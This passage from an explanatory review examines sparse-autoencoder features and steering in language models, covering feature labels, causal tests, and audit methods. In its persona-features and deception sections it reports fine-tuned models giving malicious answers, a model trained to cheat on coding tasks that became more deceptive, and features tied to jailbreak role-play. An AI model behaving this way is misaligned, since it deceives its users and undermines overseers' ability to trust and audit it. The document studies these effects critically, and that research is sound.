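Louapre, who works at Hugging Face, chose the Eiffel Tower as the concept because he lives in Paris. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and dictionaries from an earlier project on "misaligned persona" features. The dictionaries covered every fourth layer from 3 to 27, and a search on Neuronpedia found Eiffel Tower features in all seven layers. He started with layer 15 because Anthropic had steered at a middle layer. Only feature 21576 clearly matched the concept there. It is active on about one token in 14,000, and its largest observed activation is 4.77.

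The feature's usefulness couldn't be predicted from the tokens it promotes. Neuronpedia's list of them includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and nothing obviously connected with Paris or towers. But coherent lists are much less common before the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so an incoherent list at layer 15 isn't a good reason to reject a candidate feature.

Louapre measured success with AxBench's three ratings, for the concept (c), instruction following (i) and fluency (f), using OpenAI's gpt-oss as the judge. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean:

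H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is zero whenever any of the ratings is zero. An ideal unsteered answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, so its ordinary average is 1.33 but its harmonic mean is 0. Judged by the ordinary average, the best steering strength would have been zero.

Louapre took the test questions from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 instructions, and used half to choose the settings and half for the final scores. He first added the feature direction at strengths from 0 to 14, with 50 prompts at each strength. Below 5, the answers were similar to those without steering. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly at around 7 to 9. At higher strengths the concept disappeared again, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The harmonic mean was noisy even with 50 prompts, but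 it peaked at a strength of 8.5, which is about half the typical activation length at that layer and 1.8 times the feature's largest observed value.

This is far below the strength in Anthropic's paper. Ten times the maximum would be 47.7, or roughly three times the typical activation length. In Louapre's trials almost anything above 20 produced gibberish, and he couldn't explain why such high values had worked in Claude. The bridge feature's maximum may be a much smaller share of the activation length in Claude, so that 10 times the maximum is still a moderate change. Outsiders don't have the measurements from Claude needed to check this.

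For the final test, Louapre used the 400 remaining prompts to compare steering at 8.5 with a system prompt that told the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and about 27% of their three-token sequences were repeats. The system prompt did better on every measure, averaging 1.55 for fluency. Its harmonic mean was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for steering.

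An answer with no zero ratings has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers received a zero on at least one measure. Louapre's average is higher than the roughly 0.2 that AxBench reported for SAE steering, but the two studies used different models, concepts and dictionaries.

He then tried to improve the steering by clamping the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. Clamping worked better, but the reason isn't obvious. It keeps the value from going above 8.5 when the feature is already active, so you might expect it to reduce repetition rather than make the tower appear more often.

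Louapre hypothesizes that the model has other features that counteract steering, and that a fixed value makes this harder. He gives the example of a model that writes "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." Templeton and colleagues saw something similar when they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Louapre leaves the search for such features to future work.

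Louapre also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often, and added a mild penalty on tokens it had already used. The answers became less repetitive and more fluent, and the tower still appeared as often. Since both settings affect sampling rather than the feature, this improvement isn't evidence of better steering. AxBench had left out the penalty because such penalties often don't reflect normal use.

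Louapre expected a bigger gain from steering on several features at once. He had found 19 candidates and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, because he thought middle layers were more likely to represent abstract concepts. Trying every combination of strengths for the eight features would have taken far too long, so he used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of past trials to estimate how other combinations would score and to choose which one to try next.

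Steering on two features, and then on all eight, made the answers more fluent and better at following instructions, but the tower appeared a little less often. The harmonic mean was only slightly higher than with one feature. The features may have been redundant, since the ones in layers 15 and 19 share several top example texts. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

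The judge also sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure, so the concept scores may be too low. Louapre thought the model with the plain instruction mentioned the tower perfunctorily, though this evidently did little to lower its scores. He tested only one concept in one model, so the results don't show whether the tower is typical.

### Coffee, coffins and other features of Llama 3.1

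In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined many more features, but each only briefly. They tested Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that those features can steer a model. They counted a feature as representing a human concept only if it was reliably active on the concept and changing it changed the concept's role in the output. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope's 32K residual-stream dictionaries.

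Their first candidate, feature 9463 at layer 18, did well on both tests. Its label is "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, though not on specialist words such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". They also wrote sentences for each level of Anthropic's four-point scale, on topics ranging from vacuum energy to cappuccino, and the feature's values rose with each level. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the feature was steered at a strength of 2, it wrote about coffee.

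The main text describes this intervention as scaling, but according to the appendix, it adds the feature vector multiplied by the strength. Addition fits the result better, since a coffee feature is presumably inactive on "My favorite drink is" and scaling an inactive feature would do nothing. The strengths in this paper are therefore not multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as Anthropic's are, so the two sets of strengths can't be compared directly.

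Several features for more abstract concepts also behaved as their labels suggested. A feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful prompt about summer into a sorrowful one, and a feature for lists made the model explain photosynthesis as a labelled list.

The coffin in the paper's title comes from feature 30028 at layer 29. Its label is "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. It wrote about a coffin when unsteered, and used words such as "casket" when this feature was turned down. A feature with a label about Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on "exposure" in photography, and turning it down removed the word there too.

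Ronge and colleagues take these cases as evidence against the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. The cases are certainly evidence against trusting the labels, but in each one the feature's activity matched its steering effect, and only the label was wrong. A near-miss test with words such as "coffin" would have revealed the mistake before any steering. Layer 29 is close to the output, where many features promote particular tokens, so a "coff" feature there isn't very surprising.

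Labels were no more reliable for choosing among similarly labelled features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list, but only two were, by normalised score. One feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even when the next word was "poison".

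Across all 32 layers, more than 150 labels mention coffee. Three features at different layers share the label "references to coffee", but they are active on different words and steer differently. That may be partly because each layer's SAE was trained separately, and because a three-word label leaves out a lot.

Some labels were very inaccurate. One feature at layer 15 has a label about climate change but is active on about 97% of all tokens. Other features have very high values, up to 245, on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Two of these, labelled as money and weight loss, could still steer the model towards those topics, but the output was somewhat more erratic than with other features.

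The results also depended on the strength in ways that were hard to predict:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | margarita | coffee at 5, hot tea first at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

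The tennis result may have occurred because soccer peaked at a lower strength than tennis, as "tower" did before "bridge" in the previous section's example. It could also be chance, since the paper shows one 70-token continuation per setting, sampled with a fixed seed. The switch from coffee to tea is harder to explain this way. Ronge and colleagues see it as an early sign that the output is breaking down, because the grammar also starts to suffer at strength 8.

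The experiments are better evidence about open tools than about Anthropic's results. Anthropic's largest dictionary has 1,024 times as many features as each Llama Scope dictionary, so it may have separate features for things that share a single feature in Llama Scope, such as the different kinds of exposure. Ronge and colleagues also had no access to Claude's features, so they had to assume that Llama's resemble them.

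They conclude that the method works in selected cases but often isn't reliable enough for safety-critical uses. They want researchers to focus less on what activates a feature and more on the effects of changing it. One of their arguments uses Anthropic's own measurements. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's answer changed. The size of this change had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active the feature had been, compared with 0.81 for an estimate of the effect calculated from the model's gradients.

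Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't representative. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if the method is meant for safety-critical settings, which seems fair. Someone choosing a feature for an ordinary experiment would also want to know how common such failures are, which can't be estimated from a collection of examples like this.

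## Using steering to test explanations of model behaviour

Suppose a feature is active whenever a model declines to answer a question. The feature may cause the model to decline, or an obscure name in the question may activate the feature and separately lead the model to decline. You can't tell these explanations apart by observing the feature, however many questions you collect. Steering can help because it changes the feature and leaves the question and the weights unchanged. If the model now answers, the intervention must be the reason.

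Fully showing that a feature causes refusals takes two tests. Turning the feature up on questions the model normally answers tests whether it is enough to produce a refusal. Removing it on questions the model normally refuses tests whether those refusals depend on it. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if several features can each trigger a refusal, any of them is enough, but removing just one may change nothing.

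### Three doubts

Steering directly shows the effect of the vector you added. There are three reasons to doubt that this effect explains how the model normally works.

Steering may push a feature outside its natural range. When a feature is set to several times its maximum, later layers may respond in a way they never do otherwise, so the result may not explain the model's normal behaviour. Removing a feature by setting it to zero is less open to this doubt, because most features are inactive on most tokens.

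The direction may also overlap with those of other concepts. In the toy dictionary, adding 10 units of feature 3's direction, (0.6, 0.8), raises the activation's dot product with feature 1's direction by 6 and with feature 2's by 8. A later layer that reads either of those directions gets a stronger signal too, so the behaviour may come from a concept that nobody meant to change.

Finally, steering along a similar direction might have the same effect. A vector of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the feature direction moves the activation 90% as far along it, so a successful experiment doesn't show that the SAE has found the exact direction the model uses. Quite different directions may also work, so matched controls matter. When Liu and Deng removed features that promote a coherent set of tokens, they paired each one with a control feature from the same layer that was active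 on the same token and had a matched norm. The chosen feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model represents that it recognises a name, and whether this representation affects its answers. The paper uses Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeats the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

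They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. For every feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

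They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, which ruled out any feature that worked only for basketball players. They chose a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature is active on both "Michael Joordan" and "Wilson Brown", an invented player with an ordinary name, so it doesn't just detect misspellings.

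To test whether this correlation is causal, the researchers asked the instruct model 100 questions about unknown names and steered on the last token of the name and on the special tokens after the question. As a control, they also steered on ten random features at the same layer and strength. Turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, for all four kinds of name. Turning up the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model answered a question about Wilson Brown with invented facts. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

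They tested the other half of the claim by removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights. For each row w of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, with d scaled to length 1, they computed:

w′ = w − (w · d)d

No part of the model could then write anything along d, and refusals fell sharply.

In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names. Turning up the unknown-name feature lowered this attention even for known names, and turning up the known-name feature raised it. This change in attention is an intermediate step in explaining how the feature has its effect, and other researchers can check it.

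The strongest objection is to the size of the steering vectors, which Ferrando and colleagues made about twice as long as the activations themselves. Adding such a vector at right angles to the activation gives a result with a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the original, so much of the information about the name is obscured. A model that can no longer tell whom the question is about might well refuse, whatever the added direction stands for. The comparison with random features is a good answer to this objection, because adding them obscures the name just as much.

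The removal test avoids large values, so it is better evidence that refusals depend on this direction. But it acts on every token and every layer, so it also removes any other concepts that use the direction, and the ten random features were a control only for steering. It seems safe to conclude that the direction influences whether the model refuses. The results are weaker evidence that the model has knowledge of its own knowledge, because a representation of how familiar a name is could also produce them.

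### Reasoning features

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this behaviour in a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They trained their own dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 19, using equal parts chat and reasoning text.

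Their search starts from vocabulary. They picked ten words that are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in model solutions to the same problems, and that people use when thinking aloud, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Each feature then gets a score:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average value divided by the sum of all features' average values. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after. H is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. Human readers reviewed the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to be about uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

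Steering added twice the feature's maximum value along its direction. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The table shows four of the seven features that Galichin and colleagues tested on more benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, based on the majority answer from four attempts. Each entry gives the change from that score in percentage points, followed in brackets by the change in average answer length in thousands of tokens.

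| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1.3) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −3.5 (−1.2) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2.3) | +2.2 (+0.2) | +2.0 (+0.6) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1.7) | +0.8 (+0.8) | +1.0 (+1.1) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−0.4) | +1.8 (−0.3) | +3.0 (−0.4) |

Galichin and colleagues summarise this as better performance with longer reasoning, with gains of up to 13.4 points on AIME and up to 20.5% more tokens on MATH-500. But these two figures come from different features. Steering on feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME but made the answers slightly shorter. The largest increase in answer length on MATH-500 came from feature 16778, which raised the score there by only 0.8 points.

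The gains are also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 13.4 points is four more problems solved. MATH-500 was used both to set the steering strength and to screen the 46 features, so some of the improvement on it is probably luck. The results table has no row for a random direction or an unrelated feature, which would show how often steering by the same amount in an arbitrary direction helps. The quality of the dictionary is also unclear, because the 2025 version of the paper reports an explained variance of 68.5%, while the conference version, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), reports 84.2% at almost the same L0.

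A more basic problem is that the search rewards features for being active around certain words. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could score well. It could even raise accuracy, because "wait" prompts the model to continue, which can lead it to check its work. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that simple interventions on words can substantially improve scores on these benchmarks. They test whether supposed reasoning features respond to reasoning or to the words that usually come with it.

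Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to pick up cue words more readily than the reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as "wait", that contributes 3 units along one direction. The reasoning also contributes about 3 units, but it varies so much between texts that its contribution is spread over 100 directions, typically with about 0.3 in each. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 shrinks every value by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue's value falls from 3 to 2.5, while about nine in ten of the other values become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised decoder. They present the proof as motivation for their experiments because it leaves out how real SAEs train.

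The experiments cover 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, some of which use Galichin's dictionary. For each, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. This was enough to raise the activity of 45–90% of the features by a statistically significant amount. For Galichin's dictionary, the figure was 77% with mathematics problems as the reasoning text and 59% with general questions.

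Gemini 3 Pro examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. It guessed what each feature detects and had up to ten rounds to write counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning that still activated the feature above half its maximum, or paraphrases of real reasoning that kept its activation below 5% of the maximum. The procedure found both kinds for every feature and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

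This is strong evidence against calling a feature a "reasoning" feature just because it is more active on reasoning text, but weaker evidence against Galichin's results. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different method, so they may have tested few or none of the 46 features. They also require that a feature stay active when the reasoning is reworded. A feature for expressing doubt would fail that test whenever the paraphrase sounds confident, but could still affect how long the model works on a problem. It would help to know how often features whose meaning nobody disputes pass the same procedure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features.

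Their steering experiment is also inconclusive. They steered the 12B version of Gemma 3 on three features, again at twice the maximum, and describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. But steering on one of the features cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer, and the drop is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

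Galichin and colleagues have shown that steering on some features changes how long the model reasons, and perhaps how well, but they have not shown that those features constitute its reasoning.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In early 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes inside the model. They produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in any of several fields, such as health, law or car maintenance.

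They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text, and searched it in three steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average value had risen.

2. They steered the original model on each of the top 1,000 at a fixed strength, and kept the features that produced the most misaligned answers.

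3. They adjusted the strength for each remaining feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features.

The strongest of the ten features is number 10 in the ranking, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and in chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, while turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features are about sarcasm.

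Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give such advice. They suggest the misbehaviour spreads because those characters also do other harmful things. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. When the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its chains of thought sometimes contained references to a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona.

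The main weakness is how the team suppressed misalignment. They subtracted a multiple of the feature direction from every token instead of setting the feature to zero, which may have pushed the model towards the opposite of a villain. That push might make any misbehaving model polite, whatever caused the misbehaviour. The effect of turning the feature up is also less surprising than it looks, since a feature for villains' speech should make a model talk like a villain.

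The ten features were also chosen because they steered well, so their scores are somewhat inflated. Luck can't explain all of their success, because the same features worked across several misaligned models. But no single feature accounts for the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. None of the fine-tuned models had the same mix of misbehaviour as steering with any one feature produced.

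*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering on single features made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned in the strongest case, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The pattern is therefore not limited to GPT-4o or its private dictionary.

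*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, because a direction found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might just describe the result. It then uses these directions to test both halves of the causal claim, each against a control of equally many random directions. The control is needed because of superposition, which means that a set of directions large enough to hold a persona will also overlap with other concepts.

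### What the OpenAI study implies for audits

An AI company would like to use such methods to audit a model before release. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was frequent, a grader model could recognise it, and they could compare the model with its version from before a brief fine-tuning run. In a real audit, the problem may be unknown or too rare to show up in samples, and training may have changed the model so much that an SAE trained on the earlier version no longer fits.

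They tried to relax the first of these conditions by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor who read the labels could have become suspicious. The causal step is harder to do blind, because you have to know which behaviour to measure before you can tell whether steering changes it. An auditor can therefore use feature rankings to form a hypothesis, then test it with steering.

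The team also found that the toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though its misalignment score was 0%. Further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. They called the project a "positive update" on the usefulness of SAEs, which had led them to good hypotheses faster than simpler methods.

### Deception features and reports of experience

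In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding the output back into the input, then asked about direct subjective experience. Seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families described having such experience in 66–100% of trials. With other opening prompts, six of the seven almost never did. Berg and colleagues say they don't claim the models are conscious.

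They used steering to test whether these reports are role-play. This required a model with a dictionary, so they used Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. They picked features with labels about deception and role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the same opening prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment, and to answer as honestly as possible. In each trial they steered two to four of the features together, either up or down, at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 in Goodfire's units.

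The model said that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with role-play features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up. Berg and colleagues argue that if these reports were role-play, turning the features up should have made them more common. They suggest that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experience.

When the opening prompt was about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or when there was no opening prompt, the model never reported experience, whether the features were turned up or down. This makes it unlikely that turning the features down simply makes the model say yes. Steering also had no consistent effect on prompts for violent, sexual or other content that models learn to avoid, so it doesn't seem to switch off safety training in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions,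 the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.

The argument holds only if these features do what their labels suggest, so that turning them up makes the model deceive or play a role and turning them down makes it more honest. If even some of them behave like the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which made disclaimers rarer when turned up, the result no longer supports the conclusion.

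The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for the labels, but it is ambiguous. Berg and colleagues compare the two steered conditions with each other. If the unsteered model also scored about 0.44, turning the features down did not improve honesty, and turning them up only made the answers worse. Steering on almost any feature might do that at a high enough strength. Steering on unrelated features would test this, but the trials draw features at random only from the deception and role-play group.

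Another possible explanation is that companies train chat models to deny being conscious, and the steering weakens that one habit without making the model more truthful. The check with violent and sexual content doesn't rule this out, since a model could lose a narrow habit and keep the broader ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In experiments on three open models, removing a direction connected with refusals increased the models' reports about their own internal states. The paper warns that such methods could produce "more convincing but unfaithful self-reports".

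Several further tests could help decide between these explanations. You could check whether the features are active when the model says something false because it was told to, and inactive when it is merely mistaken. You could also ask questions with known answers, such as whether the model has a body or remembers yesterday's conversations. If turning the features down makes the model more honest, it should still deny both. And you could leave out the request for an honest answer, because a feature about deception may well respond to the word "honestly" in the question.

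For now, the experiment shows that these directions strongly affect what one model says about itself after one kind of prompt, but it doesn't show which of the answers is honest.

### A checklist for causal claims

These questions apply to any paper that uses steering to explain a behaviour, and to your own experiments:

1. **What is the claim?** "This feature can produce the behaviour" needs only an experiment that turns it up. "The model behaves this way because of this feature" also needs one that removes it from the model while it is showing the behaviour.

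2. **How did the researchers remove it?** Subtracting a fixed amount is weaker evidence than setting the feature to zero.

3. **How far did they move the activation?** An effect that appears only at several times the feature's natural maximum says less about normal behaviour.

4. **What were the controls?** Check that they matched the real intervention in size, tokens and number of directions, and that removal had its own control.

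5. **Is there an unsteered result?** A difference between "turned up" and "turned down" could come entirely from one of them.

6. **Did the features have to work to be included?** If the researchers kept the best of many candidates, look for a final test on new prompts. On a small benchmark, convert percentage points into numbers of questions.

7. **Does the conclusion depend on the label?** Replace the label with "feature 4395" and see whether the argument still holds. If it doesn't, look for tests of the label on near misses and paraphrases, and for evidence that steering has the effect the label suggests.

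8. **Could the steering have damaged the model?** A drop in accuracy or a rise in refusals may only mean that the model has lost track of the question. Read some of the answers.

9. **What else would explain the result?** The best experiments include a case where the rival explanation predicts something different, such as a question about the model whose answer is known.

10. **Has anyone repeated it?** A second model is good evidence, and so is a second dictionary for the same model, since dictionaries can differ in the features they contain.

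## Uses of open dictionaries other than steering

A dictionary's encoder turns any text into a list of active features, which researchers use to trace how a model arrives at an answer, to compare benchmarks and to classify text. The Qwen Team has also used its dictionaries to train models. Simpler methods exist for most of these jobs, so the results are hard to judge unless they are compared with those methods.

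### Tracing a computation with transcoders

SAEs can find features before and after an MLP, but they don't describe what the MLP does in between, which makes it hard to tell whether an earlier feature caused a later one. Dunefsky (2024) explains in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Raising the earlier feature by one unit might therefore have a large effect on the later feature in one text and none in another.

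A transcoder is a stand-in for the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it reads the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output instead of rebuilding what it read. Because a layer adds its MLP's output to the residual stream, transcoder feature i adds its value times its direction, fᵢdᵢ. A feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder row, eⱼ. Before the threshold, feature i therefore contributes this much to feature j:

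fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ)

The dot product eⱼ · dᵢ depends only on the weights, so it stays the same when the text changes the value fᵢ. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the dot product is 1, so feature i contributes 4 when its value is 4 and 2 when its value is 2. You can look for strong links in the weights alone, then check which of them matter on a particular prompt.

Attention also carries information between tokens. To keep the links linear, researchers fix the attention pattern and the normalisation scaling at their values on the prompt. The trace therefore leaves out any effect a feature has on where the model attends. It would miss part of how the unknown-name feature in the previous section works, since turning that feature up reduced attention to the name.

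Dunefsky trained transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. These transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses much wider transcoders, with 163,840 features each, to trace how models plan.

Gemma Scope 2 has three extensions of these methods:

- **Skip transcoders** add a term Wx to the output, where x is the MLP's input and W is a learned matrix. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and W can handle that part without using up features. The links between features stay linear. Google DeepMind found the skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends using them.
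- **Crosscoders** train on several layers at once. Separate SAEs may learn the same concept again at each layer, whereas one crosscoder feature can represent it in all of them. Google's crosscoders cover four layers per model and are "weakly causal", meaning that each feature's encoder uses one layer and its decoder can rebuild only that layer and later ones.
- **Cross-layer transcoders** let a feature contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, a feature in the first layer needs 26 decoder vectors. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google released these only for the 270M and 1B models.

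McDougall and colleagues compared single-layer and cross-layer transcoders using attribution graphs, which show the active features on a prompt and the links between them, pruned to those that matter for the next token. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction. Skip connections reduced the number for both kinds. Smaller graphs are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

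The simpler way to test a link is to remove the earlier feature from the original model and measure what changes, as Liu and Deng did for attention. This takes a separate run for every feature and doesn't show which path the effect takes through the model. But it tests the model itself, whereas a transcoder graph describes an approximation of the model. It makes sense to use the graph to find candidate links and then confirm them by removing features.

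### Comparing benchmarks

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team argues that benchmarks often test the same skill repeatedly, and proposes using features to measure how often. For example, a question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks what percentage of someone's spools of thread are blue, and a question in MATH, a harder set, asks what percentage of someone's socks are red.

For each question, the team records the features active on the last token, then combines them into one set for the whole benchmark. The overlap between benchmarks A and B is:

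overlap(A, B) = (number of features active in both) / (number active in A)

MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, but GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Since the shared features are the same in both cases, MATH activates about six times as many features as GSM8K. The team concludes that a test suite with MATH in it can safely drop GSM8K. This conclusion seems too strong, since MATH misses 37% of GSM8K's features, and a broad benchmark will tend to cover much of a narrow one.

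Better evidence that the measure captures something useful comes from 28 pairs of benchmarks. The team compared a symmetric version of the overlap with how similarly the two benchmarks in each pair scored a group of models. The correlation was 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability. The pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they aren't independent.

A related score estimates redundancy within one benchmark from how quickly additional questions stop activating new features. Over 17 benchmarks, it had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of how well small samples of questions preserve the ranking of models. The direct measure used 26 checkpoints that differed in training time and data mix, so it isn't clear how well the result applies to models from different developers. The team also didn't try a measure that needs less compute, such as shared vocabulary, so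 the SAE may not be necessary.

### Detecting toxic text

The Qwen Team also used features from dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B to classify toxic text in 13 languages. It had about 5,000 examples per language, half of them toxic, and held back 1,000 for testing. It used the rest to score every feature in every layer. The score, similar to the one Ferrando and colleagues used for names, is the share of toxic texts on which the feature is active minus the share of clean ones.

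A feature counts as active on a text if it is active on any token. The team selected up to ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active. You can trace each positive result to a particular feature and token.

On English texts, the best layer of each model had an F1 score above 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that are flagged). Using more than a few features helped little, perhaps because each extra feature can add false alarms. If ten features are each active on a different 2% of clean texts, the classifier wrongly flags 20% of clean texts. The classifier kept about 99% of its performance when its features were chosen using a tenth of the examples.

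Features chosen on English text also worked fairly well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese, and especially in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. When the team chose features separately for each language, the lists overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. This suggests that some features respond to more than particular English words.

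The F1 score depends on half the test texts being toxic. On such a test, labelling every text toxic scores 0.67, and a classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones scores 0.90. If only one message in a hundred is toxic, about 92% of the messages that classifier flags will be clean.

The team presents its method as a way to avoid training a classifier, but choosing the features takes the same kind of labelled examples as training one. The team doesn't compare the method with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the raw activation and needs no dictionary.

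### SAE probes against linear probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They tested Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. For each SAE probe, they chose the features whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained logistic regression on those features' values. The probes on raw activations included logistic regression and small neural networks.

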